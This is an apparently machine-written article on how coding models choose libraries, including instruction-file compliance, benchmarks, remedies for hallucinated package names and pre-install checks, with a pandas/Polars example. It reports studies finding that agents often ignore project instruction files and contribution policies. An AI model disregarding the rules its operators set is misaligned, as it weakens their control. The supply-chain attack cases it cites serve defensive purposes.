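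Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how much agents use each package, as Spotify does with musicians. This would restore the link between use and reward, but it would also send most of the money to packages that models already favour and give people a new reason to inflate usage figures.

### Writing code instead of installing it

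A library loses users when models choose a rival, and also when models write the code themselves instead of using a library. Market share doesn't always reveal the second kind of loss. Suppose that 100 new projects would have split 60–40 between libraries A and B, but models write their own code in 20% of each group. A then has 48 projects and B has 32. A's share of the projects that use either library is still 60%, although both have lost a fifth of their users.

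When a rival tool wins, its users still share a maintainer, which users of custom code don't have. Custom code does avoid invented package names and vulnerabilities inherited from other packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) makes this point about Python code that uses only built-in modules. Custom code could also have its own feedback loop, if later models are trained on many projects that install very few packages. Neither the toy model nor the one by Koren and colleagues covers this, because in both, every user picks an existing tool.

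Direct evidence on libraries is lacking, and the evidence on commercial software is mixed. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because coding agents let it build what it needed. But the share of US software investment that went to purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Companies may also be more willing to replace a product they pay for than a free library.

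### When uniformity does harm

Shared tools have benefits. More users find more faults, new colleagues already know how the tool works, and programs fit together more easily. If A and B are equally good, a rise in A's share from 60% to 75% might help more people than it hurts. Even a somewhat worse tool can be the better choice for a project whose maintainers will depend on help from others.

The case for harm is stronger for tools that have not yet had a chance to improve. A new library needs early users to find its faults and missing features. If models keep its share at 19% when most people would prefer it, it may never become as good as it could have been, and nobody would notice the loss.

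So far, models have not shut out new tools, and recent agents often choose Drizzle and Vitest over older rivals. But such fast changes are also a risk for maintainers, who could lose many potential users when a company releases a new model, even if their library has not become worse.

None of the adoption studies measured whether the effect was harmful. Batikas counted which packages projects depended on, but that can't show whether the projects that chose a familiar package would have done better with another.

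## What changes a model's choice of library

A user who knows which library a job needs can name it in the prompt. Other remedies are for users who don't know, or for teams that can't check every prompt. They range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model, but researchers have rarely tested them on a choice between real libraries.

### Asking for reasons first

Twist and colleagues tried three additions to their prompts with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder. One told the model to think step by step about which programming language to use and why, another to double-check its reasoning for the language before writing code, and the last to rank the best languages and use that ranking to inform its choice. The trial reused the five projects for which Python is a poor fit, so it tested the choice of language, not of library.

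The table compares the code with the advice each model had given earlier. The averages come from the percentages that Twist and colleagues report.

| Addition to the prompt | Cases where the model mostly used its top recommendation | Average share of answers that used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Think step by step | 8 of 10 | 69% |
| Double-check | 7 of 10 | 55% |
| List languages first | 8 of 10 | 79% |

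For the low-latency trading platform, GPT-4o-mini switched from always using Python to always using C++ when it listed languages first. It also began to use Rust, which no model had used in the main test. For the parallel processing library, it mostly wrote Rust with all three additions, although it had earlier ranked C++ first. Some mismatches may be less serious than they look, because the researchers compared the code with the model's earlier advice. A model that wrote a new list and followed it could still count as contradicting itself.

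The additions may also make a model less likely to write code. When Qwen-2.5-Coder had to think step by step about the parallel processing library, the languages in the published results accounted for only 46% of its answers, and many of the others probably contained no code.

Asking a model to list options first would probably change its choice of library less than its choice of language. Listing options helps when the model recommends something better than what it uses by default, as with these languages, but in the main study models often recommended the same libraries they used. A prompt that states what the server must do might change both the recommendation and the code, but this trial did not vary the requirements.

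### Instruction files and package lists

A sentence added to a prompt affects only that conversation, so teams put lasting rules in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents load at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects that have such files, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

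Agents used uv, a tool that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the project's instruction file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. A project whose instruction file names uv probably also uses it, which could explain part of the gap. But agents also used uv more when they had an instruction file than when they had none.

Context files did not clearly help agents solve more tasks. Developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness from general style guides in three Python projects. Neither result is evidence against using a file to set library choices, because the aim there is to make agents use the team's library.

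Agents seem to follow instructions less reliably in everyday work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files from 268 projects with 6,541 changes that agents made in those projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in about 60% of the changes it applied to. They tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never.

Small samples exaggerate that split. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so their scores could only be 0% or 100%. Because the scripts that measured compliance checked the finished files instead of the agent's edits, an agent could get credit for using a library that was already in the project.

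A rule also has to be somewhere the agent will read it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey projects' policies on AI-written contributions. The agents opened the file containing the policy only 12 times in 347 runs. A list of approved packages may also go unread if it is in a separate policy document, whereas an instruction file loads automatically.

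The best direct test of lists that approve or forbid libraries has been planned but not yet run. The June 2026 protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* sets out nine hypotheses about Claude Code and Codex. For each point where an agent could import a library, the researchers will list the five candidates with the most downloads over 90 days. One instruction file will approve those five and another will forbid them. The researchers will then check whether the agent's choice is on the list.

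The forbidden list is a harder test than the approved list. An agent would probably choose one of the five most downloaded libraries anyway, so it may not have to change anything to obey the approved list. When those five are forbidden, it must find a less common library or write its own code. The protocol also compares a mild preference for existing libraries with a ban on writing the feature from scratch, and checks whether agents tell the user about every dependency they add.

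Each condition will have 100 sessions, one for each combination of agent, project, stage and language. Because an agent may choose differently on another run, the researchers will first repeat one project five times. If agents make the same build-or-import decision every time in fewer than 80% of the repeated cases, the researchers will run every session three times. They have published no results, so it is unknown how well approved and forbidden lists control agents' choice of libraries.

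The closest evidence is Catal and colleagues' test of cloud services. Models almost never chose a maker's service that was left off the list, and its position on the list also affected their choice. A team that approves several libraries for one job should therefore say when to use each, because otherwise their order on the list may determine which one the model picks. When a rule must always hold, a program that blocks the installation is safer than an instruction. YUL blocks stale versions this way.

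### Documentation and a proposed benchmark

Supplying documentation helps a model use an unfamiliar library, but there is little evidence that it changes which library the model picks. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose the library for each task themselves instead of letting the model choose. The June 2026 protocol will test the model's choice by giving agents a tool that searches PyPI or npm for packages that suit a described need. This could show an agent libraries it would not have suggested unaided, though a search that ranks packages by downloads could still lead it to pick the usual ones.

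Developers of models also need a way to measure whether these choices improve. In January 2026 Singla and colleagues proposed DepDec-Bench, a benchmark that would score an agent's dependency decisions as well as whether its code passes the tests. It has four kinds of task:

- The project already has a suitable package, and the agent should use it.
- The project lacks something it needs, and the agent should add an approved package.
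- The agent could add a package but doesn't need one.
- The agent must change a version without choosing one that is forbidden or known to be vulnerable.

In one example, an agent must fix how a program reads dates. It passes if it uses the `dateutil` package already in the project, and fails if it adds another package or writes its own date reader. In another, it must verify a digital signature, and writing its own cryptography counts as unsafe. Custom code is wrong in both examples, but a task of the third kind could require it.

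Singla and colleagues plan to write each task in two versions, one that states the rules and one that leaves them out. An agent that does well only when it sees the rules can follow a policy but may not make sound decisions without one. They also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already contains a suitable package, which would show whether the agent checks what the project already contains or chooses out of habit.

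The proposal includes no scores for current agents and would not directly test whether a less popular library does a job better. If the approved packages were mostly well-known ones, an agent could get a high score while keeping its usual defaults.

### Remedies for invented names

Researchers have tested more remedies for invented package names than for poor library choices, because invented names are easier to identify. Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies on two older open models.

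For retrieval, the researchers had Llama 2 write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. For each request, they searched for the five closest matches and added them to the prompt in the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For self-correction, the model checked whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it classified them as invalid, tried again up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 earlier answers after removing the invented names. The table gives the share of packages that did not exist.

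| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-correction | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share that DeepSeek solved in one attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. This may be because the training examples paired requests or code with lists of package names, so the models were trained to list packages instead of writing programs. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) proposes a narrower change to the model that needs only a few examples.

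Self-correction barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to label any package valid. Retrieval helped both models, but it drew only on popular packages, so it could reduce invented package names while strengthening the models' preference for popular libraries.

Later tests show that neither retrieval nor self-correction works everywhere. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate for eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1% across four languages. But in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average from 23% to 36%, probably because the search index or search settings for npm were poor.

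For Rust, Zheng and colleagues found that retrieval changed the error rate by less than two percentage points and self-correction lowered it by two to three. Many of the errors probably came from the script that counted them, and no remedy could have removed those.

Warning a model may make it name fewer packages of any kind. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o-mini with 20,721 programming questions. With one warning prompt, the number of packages in its code fell from 1,925 to 1,398. In a longer procedure, the model first confirmed that each package existed, then rewrote the code using only the confirmed ones. This reduced invented names without greatly reducing the number of packages.

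*PackMonitor* goes further by checking package names against the registry's list as the model writes them, so the model cannot complete an unlisted name. This can eliminate nonexistent packages, but not unsafe or unsuitable ones.

### What to check before installing

A check for existence stops working once someone registers the invented name, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`.

A real package may also have little to do with the task. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* based each request on one package and listed the ten packages with the most similar descriptions, including the original. Only about 15% of the packages the models recommended were on that list. This figure is rough because a useful supporting package would count as a miss.

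A fuller check examines at least five things, and each can miss something:

| What to check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The package or version is only days old | An attacker can register a name and wait |
| Publisher | The account has no link to the intended project | Attackers can take over a real account, as they did with axios |
| Source repository | The project's own repository doesn't mention the package | Real documentation can name an unclaimed package, as MikroORM's did |
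| Purpose | The package does a different job, as `pyzenith` appears to | PromptMink's bait packages did useful work |
| Known vulnerabilities | A public database lists a flaw in this version | A new malicious package has no record yet |

Finding the package name in the project's own repository is safer than following the link on the registry page, because a publisher can list someone else's repository as the source. The check has to happen before installation, and it should also cover the new package's dependencies, since PromptMink hid its malicious code in those.

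Developers should not rely only on the model to judge a package. A script can look up the package's age, publisher and recorded vulnerabilities, while a person or a second model compares its purpose with the task. A company can also run a private registry that contains only packages it has checked, so that installing anything else fails. Spracklen and colleagues call such curated lists a blunt method that needs constant updating. If the company chooses the packages by popularity, the list will also make it harder to use anything but the usual defaults.

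### A worked request

Suppose a user writes, "Write a script that totals sales by region from `sales.csv`." A model will probably import pandas and load the whole table, and nothing in the request suggests that this could be a problem. A better request states the facts that should decide the choice:

> Total the `amount` column by `region` in `sales.csv`. The file is 40 GB and the machine has 16 GB of memory. The job runs every night and must finish within 30 minutes. The project already uses pandas, so a new dependency needs a good reason. Before writing code, compare two libraries against these requirements.

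The two obvious candidates are pandas, reading the file in chunks, and Polars. The pandas version reads only the two columns it needs, a million rows at a time, and adds up the totals:

```python
import pandas as pd

totals = None
for part in pd.read_csv("sales.csv", usecols=["region", "amount"],
                        chunksize=1_000_000):
    subtotal = part.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
    totals = subtotal if totals is None else totals.add(subtotal, fill_value=0)
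```

The Polars version describes the whole calculation first. Polars then works through the file in batches, using several processor cores:

```python
import polars as pl

totals = (
    pl.scan_csv("sales.csv")
    .group_by("region")
    .agg(pl.col("amount").sum())
    .collect(engine="streaming")
)
```

The user, or an agent, can then run each version three times on the real file and machine, recording the time and the peak memory. Suppose the averages are as follows (the figures are invented):

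| Version | Peak memory | Time | New dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, whole table | Runs out of memory | – | No |
| pandas, in chunks | 1 GB | 14 minutes | No |
| Polars | 3 GB | 3 minutes | Yes |

The totals need checking too. By default, pandas reads the text "NA" as a missing value and leaves rows with a missing region out of the groups. If the company uses "NA" for North America, that region's sales will disappear from the pandas result but not from the Polars one. The user can fix this by changing how pandas reads the column.

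With that fixed, these results justify keeping pandas. It meets both limits, the project already depends on it, and nobody is waiting for a job that runs at night. If the time limit were ten minutes, Polars would be the better choice. A request for the median sale in each region could also change the answer, because medians of separate chunks can't be combined the way totals can.
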